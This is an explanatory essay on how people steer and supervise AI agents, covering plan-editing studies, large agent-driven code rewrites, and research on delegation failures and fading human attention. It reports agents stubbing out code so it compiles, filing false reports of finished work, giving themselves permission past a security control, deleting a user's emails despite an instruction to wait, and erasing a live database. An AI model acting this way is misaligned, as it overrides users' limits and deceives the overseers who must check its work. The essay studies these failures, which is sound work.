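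The AMBIPOM prototype draws the plan as a diagram. Each box is a step for one of four specialised agents (search, mathematics, code or common sense), and arrows show how results pass between steps. Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory, all regular users of language models, answered four questions with AMBIPOM and four with a basic version. Examples included finding the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book and the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. Each question came with a starting plan that could contain errors.

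| Way to change the plan | In the basic version? | Overall favourite of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on the whole plan | Yes | 4 people |
| Comment on selected steps | No | 4 people |
| Edit by hand | Yes, single edits | 0 people |
| Merge or split steps with the model's help | No | 5 people |

The new options were popular, and people reported less mental effort with AMBIPOM than with the basic version, both when they edited the diagram (3.9 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and when they wrote comments (3.2 versus 4.0). But they answered fewer questions correctly with AMBIPOM (63.5% versus 71.2%), and the plans were slightly less complete. The time per question was about the same, at a little over eight minutes.

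With 52 attempts on each version, accuracy differed by four questions, 33 compared with 37. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra tools did harm. The study also gives no sign that they helped, although He, Kim and colleagues had predicted better plans.

One likely reason is that AMBIPOM made plans easier to edit but no easier to check. Participants carried out about 50% more operations with it, and each one could introduce a fault elsewhere in the plan. They also checked less as the session went on and they tired. Early on, they recalculated figures and inspected the results of individual steps, but later many accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

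The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours, so some of this tiredness was due to the experiment's length. A person reviewing only one plan might stay more alert.

### Which changes a model can carry out

When people describe a change in words, the result also depends on how well the model carries it out. He, Kim and colleagues tested this separately by damaging 200 correct plans in 1,150 ways, for instance by removing a step or splitting one in two. They then gave GPT-4o an instruction for undoing the damage.

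In one condition, the model rewrote the whole plan. In others, it rewrote only the selected steps, with or without seeing the rest of the plan. It could also write a list of edits for a program to apply. The researchers ran the repaired plans for 50 mathematics problems and checked the final answers.

| Repair needed | Rewrite whole plan | Rewrite selected steps | Rewrite selected steps, full plan in view | List of edits |
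| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

These percentages exclude repairs that did not fit back into the plan or that the program could not apply. Excluding them makes the lists of edits look especially better than they were, because more than a fifth of those lists contained an operation the program could not carry out.

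All four methods worked well for rewording a step. For merging consecutive steps, rewriting only the selection worked as well as rewriting the whole plan, but rewriting the whole plan was far better for adding a step or merging parallel ones. If someone selects two steps and asks for a third between them, the new step may need a number from an earlier part of the plan. A model given only the selection may have no information about that number, and it also had to leave the selection's connections to the rest of the plan unchanged.

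The options that felt safest to people were not the ones that most reliably produced a working plan. One participant compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of ruining the plan. In the test, rewriting the whole plan left at least 97% of the unaffected steps unchanged on average. The fear was still reasonable, because the test's instructions named the exact step to repair, and a tired user's comments may be much vaguer.

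Newer models may need few such repairs. He, Kim and colleagues also had three models write plans for the 200 questions from scratch. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini only five. A person reviewing GPT-5-mini's plans would have to read about 40 to find a faulty one, and would probably stop reading carefully long before then. But these were short questions with definite answers, so we can't infer much from the fall in errors about how often people would change a plan to suit themselves.

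### Feeling in control and getting better results

For work that depends on taste, the person's own judgement is part of what makes a result good. If a researcher prefers the reading list she shaped herself, her preference is some reason to consider it better, even if an outside expert sees no difference. But the ratings of Cocoa showed that feeling in control of the process is different from being pleased with the product.

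The best measurements of the finished work come from simulations. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 research reports. Each model wrote every report both alone and with the chance to ask for guidance once while planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered in line with a finished reference report. The score measured how closely the new report matched that reference.

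Guidance raised the average score by 6.4 points out of 100. It improved 74.4% of individual reports and made 19.9% worse, so even a patient user who answers consistently can lead an agent away from what they want. GPT-5.1 gained 3.4 points, from 75.6 to 79.0, while the much weaker Llama-4-Maverick gained 11.0 and still finished last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.0 points, but the cost of each report rose from $0.99 to $2.22.

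The method makes some improvement very likely, because the researchers had shortened the original requests by between 10% and 90% and the simulated user could restore much of what was missing. This is a fair model of a person who leaves things out of a request, but it doesn't cover someone who discovers a new interest halfway through, because the target report never changes. A high score means that a report resembles one acceptable answer, but a different report might have pleased a real reader just as much.

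So steering can improve results when the helper has information that the agent lacks. These studies did not test whether people produce better subjective work by steering an agent than by letting it finish and then asking for changes. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people's own projects to the two methods and asking both the owners and independent experts to judge the results some weeks later.

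### Could agents learn the preferences instead?

Some of this editing may be unnecessary, because an agent could learn what its user likes. Cocoa already uses the plans a researcher has edited as examples when it writes new ones in the same document. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a saved plan for reuse. Someone who always searches the same journals, or always wants to be home by evening, should not have to repeat that preference for every plan.

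This works best for preferences that stay the same across tasks. It is less useful for a new research question or a first trip with a baby, where past choices are a poor guide. If people form a preference partly by seeing the options, the agent may have nothing to learn until they have seen them.

Kim and colleagues therefore train models to help people find out what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of preferences, from broad to specific, and can state only those it has discovered. During training, the model gets a point for each new preference its response helps the user discover and loses up to a point for writing too much. It learns to offer several different options when the user is vague and to refine one of them when the user is clear.

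For creative writing, training raised the discovery score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 45.2%, compared with 39.0% for the same model with written instructions to help users explore. The conversations were also about a third shorter. The finished stories improved less, meeting 33.7% of the detailed preferences that at least one tested model had satisfied, up from 30.8%.

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of the model. They report that users of the trained version were more satisfied on average, starting early in the conversation. Of its users, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with instructions. Each version had about 25 users, so the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some users said that the trained model seemed to anticipate their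 thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

The training assumes that people already have leanings, and that these only become more specific. The second assumption held fairly well, since only four of the 75 conversations contained a real change of mind. But these were short, paid writing exercises that gave people little reason to reconsider. People planning a wedding or a thesis may change their minds more often.

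The first assumption is harder to test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people begin with no direction, and that the model then has more influence over what they come to want. An agent that shows a traveller only beach hotels may later record that she likes beaches. By learning from her choices, it would reinforce its own earlier selection, and she could correct this only if she saw a wider range of options.

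Even if this training worked very well, a person would still have to react to the options, but doing so could take much less effort. Most people find it easier to choose between three drafts than to rearrange a diagram, and choosing doesn't require them to understand how the agent's steps depend on each other.

### The cost in human time

Whether steering is worth the trouble depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose a user always notices when the agent fails, and then spends an hour doing the job herself. If her help raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 52%, as in Magentic-UI's most favourable simulation, it saves her an average of 13 minutes per job, so five minutes of help is worthwhile. If a better agent already succeeds 90% of the time and her help raises that to 93%, it saves less than two minutes. Spending eight minutes helping that agent, as AMBIPOM's users did on each question,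 would take much more time than it saved.

None of the three tools has such figures for real work. Mozannar and colleagues say that measuring productivity would take long controlled trials of people doing tasks with and without the system. One Cocoa user estimated that summarising 20 papers takes a day by hand and about a minute with the agent, but the estimate leaves out the time to check the summaries.

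Magentic-UI's users complained more about waiting than about anything else, and many wanted to leave the agent running in the background. One said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose." Cocoa's users disagreed about when to step in. Some ran one step at a time, because an error in an early search would waste all the work that followed. Others ran the whole plan and read the early results while the agent continued, reasoning that they could always go back. The second approach is faster when most steps are right and mistakes are easy to undo, as they are in a literature search.

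The calculation also counts every minute of involvement as a drawback. The student who got ideas from reading and tinkering would have lost some of the purpose of the project if an agent had saved those hours.

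## Rewriting large programs with one engineer directing the agents

Users of Cocoa and AMBIPOM edited plans one step at a time, which nobody could do for a job with thousands of steps, such as moving a large program from one programming language to another. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner did such a job in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. He chose the approach, set rules for the agents and used the program's existing tests to check whether the new code worked. GitHub rebuilt a program of similar size in about three and a half months, also with one engineer directing most of the work.

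### Why Sumner wanted to move Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. Sumner began writing it in 2021 in a language called Zig, and it had grown to 535,496 lines. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more of it, and if they release it too early, the program may crash. Bun kept having bugs of both kinds. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

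Rewrites have a bad reputation among programmers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how they usually overrun. A team allows nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, the new one has to catch up, and the work takes 18 months or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features, so he had ruled it out. He then set aside a week to see whether Anthropic's next model could do the rewrite.

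Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He therefore had early access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic benefits if the story makes Claude look good.

### Who did what

Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual move needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Sumner also decided that the Rust code would keep the structure of the Zig code, almost line by line, so that the team could still navigate it. Style improvements could come later.

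| Stage | Sumner | Claude agents | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Discussed translation rules with Claude for about three hours and read the resulting guides | Wrote the guides, including one on when to release each piece of memory | Reviewing agents and Sumner |
| Trial | Limited it to three files | Translated the three files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Translation | Monitored the output and changed the instructions | Translated all 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents per change |
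| Compiling | Banned long excuses for workarounds | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Rust's compiler |
| Testing | Confirmed that the tests were running, and tried commands himself | Fixed the failures | Bun's test suite |

In most stages, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but freed memory that another part of the program was still using, before that code was added to the program. In the planning puzzles, by contrast, a critic that saw the same history as the agent barely helped. Sumner does not say how many faults the reviewers missed, so it is unclear how much they helped beyond the compiler and the tests.

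The plan also changed during the project. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster, but many of the parts had circular dependencies. He had tried to fix this before the translation but had not done enough, so he had Claude work out where the affected code belonged and move it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, also places the first bulk translation before the engineering plan was final.

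### What went wrong during the 11 days

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents, which shared one folder, began to disrupt each other's work. One agent ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes, another restored them, and a third deleted them. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands and split the agents between four copies of the code.

Later Sumner asked for all the code to compile, and Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

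The test suite was much harder to pass without doing the work. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, then merged the new code into the main version.

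Approving each step would have been impractical. The agents saved 6,778 sets of changes, and at one minute each Sumner would have spent more than ten hours a day approving them. Instead, he changed the instructions so that a single new rule applied to every agent. He read a lot of the code next to the Zig original, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guides. Reading all of the new code, about a million lines, would have taken roughly a working year at 500 lines an hour.

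### GitHub's slower route

GitHub's project concerned the harness behind Copilot, its coding assistant. Stephen Toub of Microsoft led the work and described it in GitHub's own account. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the project.

| | Bun | Copilot harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines by July | More than 800,000 lines |
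| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Method | All at once | One component at a time |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

GitHub's rewrite took about nine times as long as Bun's, but users did not have to wait for the finished program. The team merged each new component into the main version, where it worked alongside the remaining TypeScript, and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the rest of the team also greatly expanded the harness during those months. Bun's 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. Eight weeks later, the first Rust version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic was already using it in its coding tool, Claude Code.

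GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the connections that let other programs use it. Toub estimates that the job took about three weeks of his own time. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. To do so in three working weeks, Toub would have had to read more than 100 lines a minute.

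InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. They averaged more than 6,000 lines each. At that scale, human reviewers can examine the design and the risky parts but probably can't check every line, so GitHub also depended on automated tests.

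### The old program as an answer key

The two engineers could leave so many steps to agents because they already had a program that did what they wanted. Anyone unsure what the new version should do could run the old one and see. The essay *What's in a codebase?* calls existing code the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day.

Bun also had the advantage that its tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check both versions. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" and saw the shared tests as one of the main things that made it possible.

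With good tests, a project can survive many mistakes. By the pⁿ formula, a sequence of thousands of steps should almost certainly include a failure, and at one point the Rust code had about 16,000 errors. But the compiler listed them all, so the agents could work through them. An error did lasting damage only if it got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests.

A faithful copy of an old program includes its faults. For example, the agents carried over a small counting error from the Zig code. A test can also depend on an accident of the old design. One of Bun's tests required an error message when a file contained 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file without an error, so it failed the test. Somebody has to decide whether such a difference is a fault or an improvement.

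The method is weaker when users depend on behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service that passes customers' requests to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but the tests did not cover all the quirks that customers relied on. So the engineers checked the new service against the old one, and teams of Claude agents traced and fixed the differences. This checking took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). The new service uses 70% less processor time.

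### Bugs that got past the tests

Sumner counts 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. The matching kind of check in Rust is left out of the released program, so the file was no longer added. The test build worked, but some pages no longer refreshed properly in the released build.

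Another fault came from a number that a code comment marked as temporary until a later phase. It was never replaced, so Bun could keep track of only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects went over the limit. As with the household and coding agents, a declared step did not happen, and neither the reviewers nor a million checks revealed it.

In reply, Sumner can point to 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. That is a good sign, but comparing the 128 fixed bugs with the 19 new ones isn't fair. The team kept working on Bun after the merge and might have fixed some of the 128 anyway, and users may still find more new bugs. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, except that it started 10% faster on Linux. Willison found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code, which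 supports the claim that it shipped. But this is evidence from only one program, and others use different parts of Bun.

### Whether people can maintain the code

A team that has not read its own code may struggle to fix it later. Sumner answers that the Rust code looks so much like the Zig code that anyone who understood one will understand the other. This is reasonable for the existing team, but a new employee who knows Rust and has never seen Zig will find the code oddly written until someone tidies it up.

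About 4% of the Rust code is also marked "unsafe", which means the compiler can't guarantee that it handles memory correctly. Most of the unsafe sections are a single line, often a call to an outside library in C or C++. Sumner expects the share to fall, but some unsafe code will remain for as long as Bun uses those libraries. Neither Sumner nor Toub gives figures on how long it takes to fix a bug in the new code compared with the old, which would be the most direct evidence on maintainability.

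### Whether other engineers could do it

Sumner created Bun and had once translated a similar program from Go to Zig by hand. Toub holds one of Microsoft's most senior technical ranks, Distinguished Engineer. Both could recognise a bad result faster than most people, and much of Sumner's contribution was knowing what to forbid the agents from doing.

Opinions of Sumner's engineering differ. Kelley says in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner's early habit of jumping into problems led to mediocre engineering, but also a lot of learning. Kelley created Zig, the language Bun was leaving, so he is not a neutral judge either. The tests and later bugs are better evidence about the new code than anyone's opinion of Sumner.

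A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a huge program in months. Sumner beat the advertisement's target by line count, but van Deursen is worried about board members in government and finance, whose old systems may have few tests and no engineer like Sumner. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that the code of an old system no longer fully describes how the system behaves, because other teams' expectations and years of improvised fixes lie outside the code.

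Newer tools package part of the method for other people. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that studies an old program and writes a plan, which a person approves once. The agents then write the new version, run both versions on identical inputs and plant defects to see whether the tests catch them. A test suite that misses planted defects would probably miss accidental ones too. But the person still has to recognise a bad plan, which most participants in the errands experiment could not do.

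### No comparison group

Each engineer estimated that his own project saved a year of work. Neither rewrite was compared with one done by hand or by agents without Sumner or Toub, so the accounts don't show how much the engineer's direction contributed and how much came from the model, the tests or the existing design. Sumner's rules may have kept the Bun rewrite from failing, or the tests might have exposed the same problems a few days later.

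Success stories are also easier to find than failures, because a company that abandons a rewrite has little reason to publish a long article about it. Engineer's Codex lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord too. The accounts show that this way of working can succeed, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

Microsoft's .NET team tried GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the code behind .NET, a widely used set of programming tools. A summary on daily.dev reports 878 pull requests and a success rate of 67.9%, ranging from 84.7% for clean-up tasks to 54.5% for making code faster. The agent did well on narrow, mechanical tasks and badly on those that needed judgement about design. Success rose from 41.7% to about 71% once the agent had proper set-up instructions. This suggests that general direction from people can matter a great deal, although better models may explain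 part of the rise.

Researchers could test this directly with Bun, because the old code and its tests are public. They could give the same starting point to several engineers, and to agents with no engineer, and compare the results. At Sumner's prices, each attempt would cost about $165,000.

### When the program is new

The 11-day rewrite relied on five years of earlier decisions. When Sumner first wrote Bun, he had to decide which tools it should include, how its commands should work and which existing software it should imitate. The agents that rewrote it didn't have to make these decisions, and Sumner postponed the main question of taste, what good Rust code for Bun should look like.

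A new program has no older version to copy. Engineer's Codex says this raises questions such as where things should go on the screen, how the interface should "feel", and whether a feature needs to exist at all. People often answer them by trial and error. A test can check that a button works, but the test has to start from somebody's idea of what the button is for.

OpenAI describes a team that handed almost all code review to agents and was then limited by how much its people could check. The team made the app's screens and records readable to its coding agent, Codex, so that Codex could reproduce bugs and confirm its own fixes. This frees people from checking whether the app works, though they still have to decide whether they like it.

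People who, like Cocoa's users, find out what they want by seeing examples have a harder time giving overall direction in advance. But agents have made examples easy to produce, and Engineer's Codex recommends many more experiments and throwaway versions. A designer who can't describe the menu she wants could have agents build three working ones and try each for a day. Once she has chosen one, the team can write tests for how it behaves, and agents can later rewrite its code without asking her to choose again.

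## Delegation in daily use: unwanted actions and fading attention

Sumner had written Bun himself, watched his agents closely for 11 days, and had more than a million automatic checks to rely on. Most people who hand work to an agent know less about the job, watch less closely, and have no such tests. In their accounts, agents took steps nobody wanted, and usage data suggest that people approve many of an agent's actions without reading them.

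### When the task succeeds and the user objects

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used the posts to draw up a list of 23 types of "delegation failure", in seven groups. A delegation failure occurs when an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect or want. A language model then searched all the posts and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of them.

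The researchers left out cases in which the model simply wasn't good enough, such as a coding problem it could not solve. The largest group (29.0%) covers agents that ran on without making progress, wasted time or money, or stopped too early. Another 17.3% of failures were false accounts, such as a report that the agent had updated a file when it had not. The two groups that concern planning and discretion make up 42.5%:

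| What the agent does | Share of failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, it rewrites much of the project |
| Departs from the expected or agreed procedure | 11.5% | It runs a clean-up that it had said it would leave for later |
| Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% | Told to stay in one folder, it edits a file in another project |
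| Takes a serious step without asking | 4.2% | It uploads new code to the project's online copy before the user has seen it |
| Makes an unsuitable plan | 1.8% | It proposes a new email service when the program already has one |
| Gets round a security control | 1.3% | It gives itself permission to change a protected file |
| Asks when it should act | 1.2% | It keeps requesting approval for edits the user has already allowed |
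| Acts outside its role | 0.8% | Asked only for advice, it rewrites the document |
| Passes work to other agents without authority | 0.6% | It starts several helpers for a small job and uses up the user's allowance |
| Fails to adapt when circumstances change | 0.5% | The payment system starts rejecting its requests, so it edits the refund records by hand and no money moves |

Most of these examples come from scenarios that a language model wrote by combining real posts, so the details are illustrative.

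In the scenario about the online copy, the agent made the changes the user had asked for, and the finished code might well have passed a test. But the user had expected to look at the changes before the agent uploaded them, and the upload overwrote a version the user was keeping clean for a pull request. Mittal and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition does not depend on whether the task succeeded. They also cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating a task when the agent had overstepped its authority, even though they rated the result a success.

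People's unstated needs therefore include limits on how an agent does the work. The woman going to Berlin could get the ticket she wanted and still be angry that the agent had emailed her client to move the meeting. TREK and most of the other tests described earlier grade the finished itinerary, basket or program, so they would not detect this kind of problem.

Reviewing the plan doesn't always help either. In the clean-up scenario, the user wanted an agent to stop creating two kinds of notification. The plan included a small program for deleting the old ones, and the agent said the user could run it later. The user read the plan and had good reason to accept it. The agent then ran a different command and erased the whole live database.

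### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but the share of tasks that failed may differ, since someone might post about one failure after a hundred successes, or never post at all. To calculate a failure rate, the researchers would need to know how many tasks these people had delegated. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a sample of 95 posts.

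Reddit posts don't show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced that type. Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Across all the types, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between the ranking by frequency on Reddit and the ranking by how many of the people surveyed had experienced each type.

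The survey doesn't give a failure rate either, because participants reported whether something had ever happened to them, not how often it happened per task. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and nearly half of all participants were software engineers.

Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). That would be a problem for human oversight, but inexperience may explain some of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining it, so types that few participants had experienced would tend to look both more serious and harder to notice. Surveys of this kind also miss failures that people never noticed.

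### The inbox that an agent began to empty

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a local computer, as an email assistant. She asked it to go through her main inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). It had gained her trust by working well for weeks on a less important test inbox (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*).

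The agent started deleting emails from the main inbox. Willison reproduced Yue's post about it and described her screenshot of the conversation. One command, which the agent had labelled "Nuclear option", would put every email from before 15 February in the trash unless it was already on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked what was going on and repeatedly tried to stop the agent, but could not do so from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb."

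TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the entire inbox was.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to the software losing the instruction to wait when it compressed earlier text. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses a long session to make room when it reaches that limit. A small test inbox may never have filled the available space, in which case weeks of success there could not have exposed the fault.

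Yue had asked for an approval step, but it existed only as a sentence in the agent's text. Oota and colleagues distinguish between giving an agent a plan as text and having a program enforce it, and the same distinction applies to permissions. If the email software had required a click from Yue before each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval, even after losing the instruction. Magentic-UI's approval steps work more like this, because software outside the acting agent determines when to pause for approval.

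The incident shows that even experts in AI safety can trust an agent too early, and that a person who notices a problem still needs a way to stop it. It is a single case, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

### The argument that supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Yue noticed because she was paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the design of agents makes it hard to keep paying attention, and that long use then erodes the skill people need to supervise them.

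Their argument begins with the user's workload. Someone using an agent has to approve actions, check facts and foresee harm while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces text faster than she can read it. Most of its requests are harmless, so she gets used to approving them.

Over time, a developer who rarely writes code also gets less practice at recognising a bad change, and a beginner may never learn to recognise one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for rare failures as the system becomes able to do more by itself.

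Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than an observed effect. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train the next version on those approvals. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will make the agent's summaries more confident and easier to skim, which makes errors harder to see.

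The paper draws on several kinds of evidence, and only some of it concerns agents:

| System | Evidence cited | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents | Experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and grew distant from the code they had to review | Attention |
| Chatbots | Early brain recordings showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model | Mental effort |
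| AI for colonoscopies | An observational study linked exposure to the AI with a risk that doctors lose skill | Skill |
| Older automation | Operators who only monitored a system lost track of what it was doing, and people supervising several unmanned vehicles became bored and distracted | Attention and readiness to take over |

The case for fading attention is therefore stronger than the case for fading skill. Programmers who stop programming plausibly get worse at it, but the evidence for lost skill comes mainly from systems that are not agents. Older automation also differs from agents. Someone using a coding agent can usually stop it and read, while the operator of a vehicle may have only seconds to take over. But an agent keeps giving its user new things to judge, while a control system does the same few things every day.

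One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions across many steps, which is much harder to follow. That is a fair point about the workload, but it doesn't settle whether people will adapt. Researchers could test this by measuring how well developers find bugs without help before and after a year of using agents. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so there is plenty of exposure to study.

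### What a 97% approval rate means

In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of sessions with a person present start with the requests switched off. The announcement argues for replacing most requests with an automatic check, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

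An approval rate alone can't show how carefully a user reviews requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might reject all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that looked odd, and so approve 97%. A user who rejected 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

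These testers behaved much more like the second user than the first. But they were not working on their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen. Developers who could lose a live database are probably more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the argument that attention fades, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the sessions that went past 50 requests may have differed in other ways.

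Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people do read some of what an agent shows them, especially when it affects the direction of the work. It doesn't show that they catch faulty plans. In the errands experiment, people trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. Claude Code users may also reject a workable plan because they want something else, since they can have preferences about a plan that they wouldn't have about a command to list the files in a folder.

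In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

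That would be a sensible way to work, but there are other explanations. Without approval requests, each turn can contain more actions, which gives users more to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, and people who had bad experiences may have given up on the tool early. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may be people adjusting the tool to their taste. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so growing trust or more ambitious tasks may explain part of it.

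Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval requests. This does not show that auto mode caused less harm, because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems raised more false alarms about auto mode, that alone would make its share of harmful sessions look lower.

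On this evidence, the high approval rate reflects a good deal of inattention. Much of it is harmless, because most commands are safe and reading each one would take up the time the agent was meant to save. It becomes neglect when the user gives the rare dangerous command no more thought than the others, and asking for approval of everything trains people to do this.

### Checking the record afterwards

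People who don't approve each action can still review the agent's record after it finishes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, this worked poorly when the record was a long list of steps. During the aquarium task, for example, the agent could not find the youth ticket price in six attempts, so it estimated the price. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

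Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with the list of requirements and assumptions, the best of the summaries that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried, and 39% with the flowchart. They also took longer with the list, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

The new interface built around this list made checking faster but barely more accurate. Participants were right 77% of the time with it and 73% with the original record, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whichever one they used.

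One likely reason is that the new interface relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Some said they would be less thorough in daily life, and one admitted they could "shut [their] brain off when using these systems."

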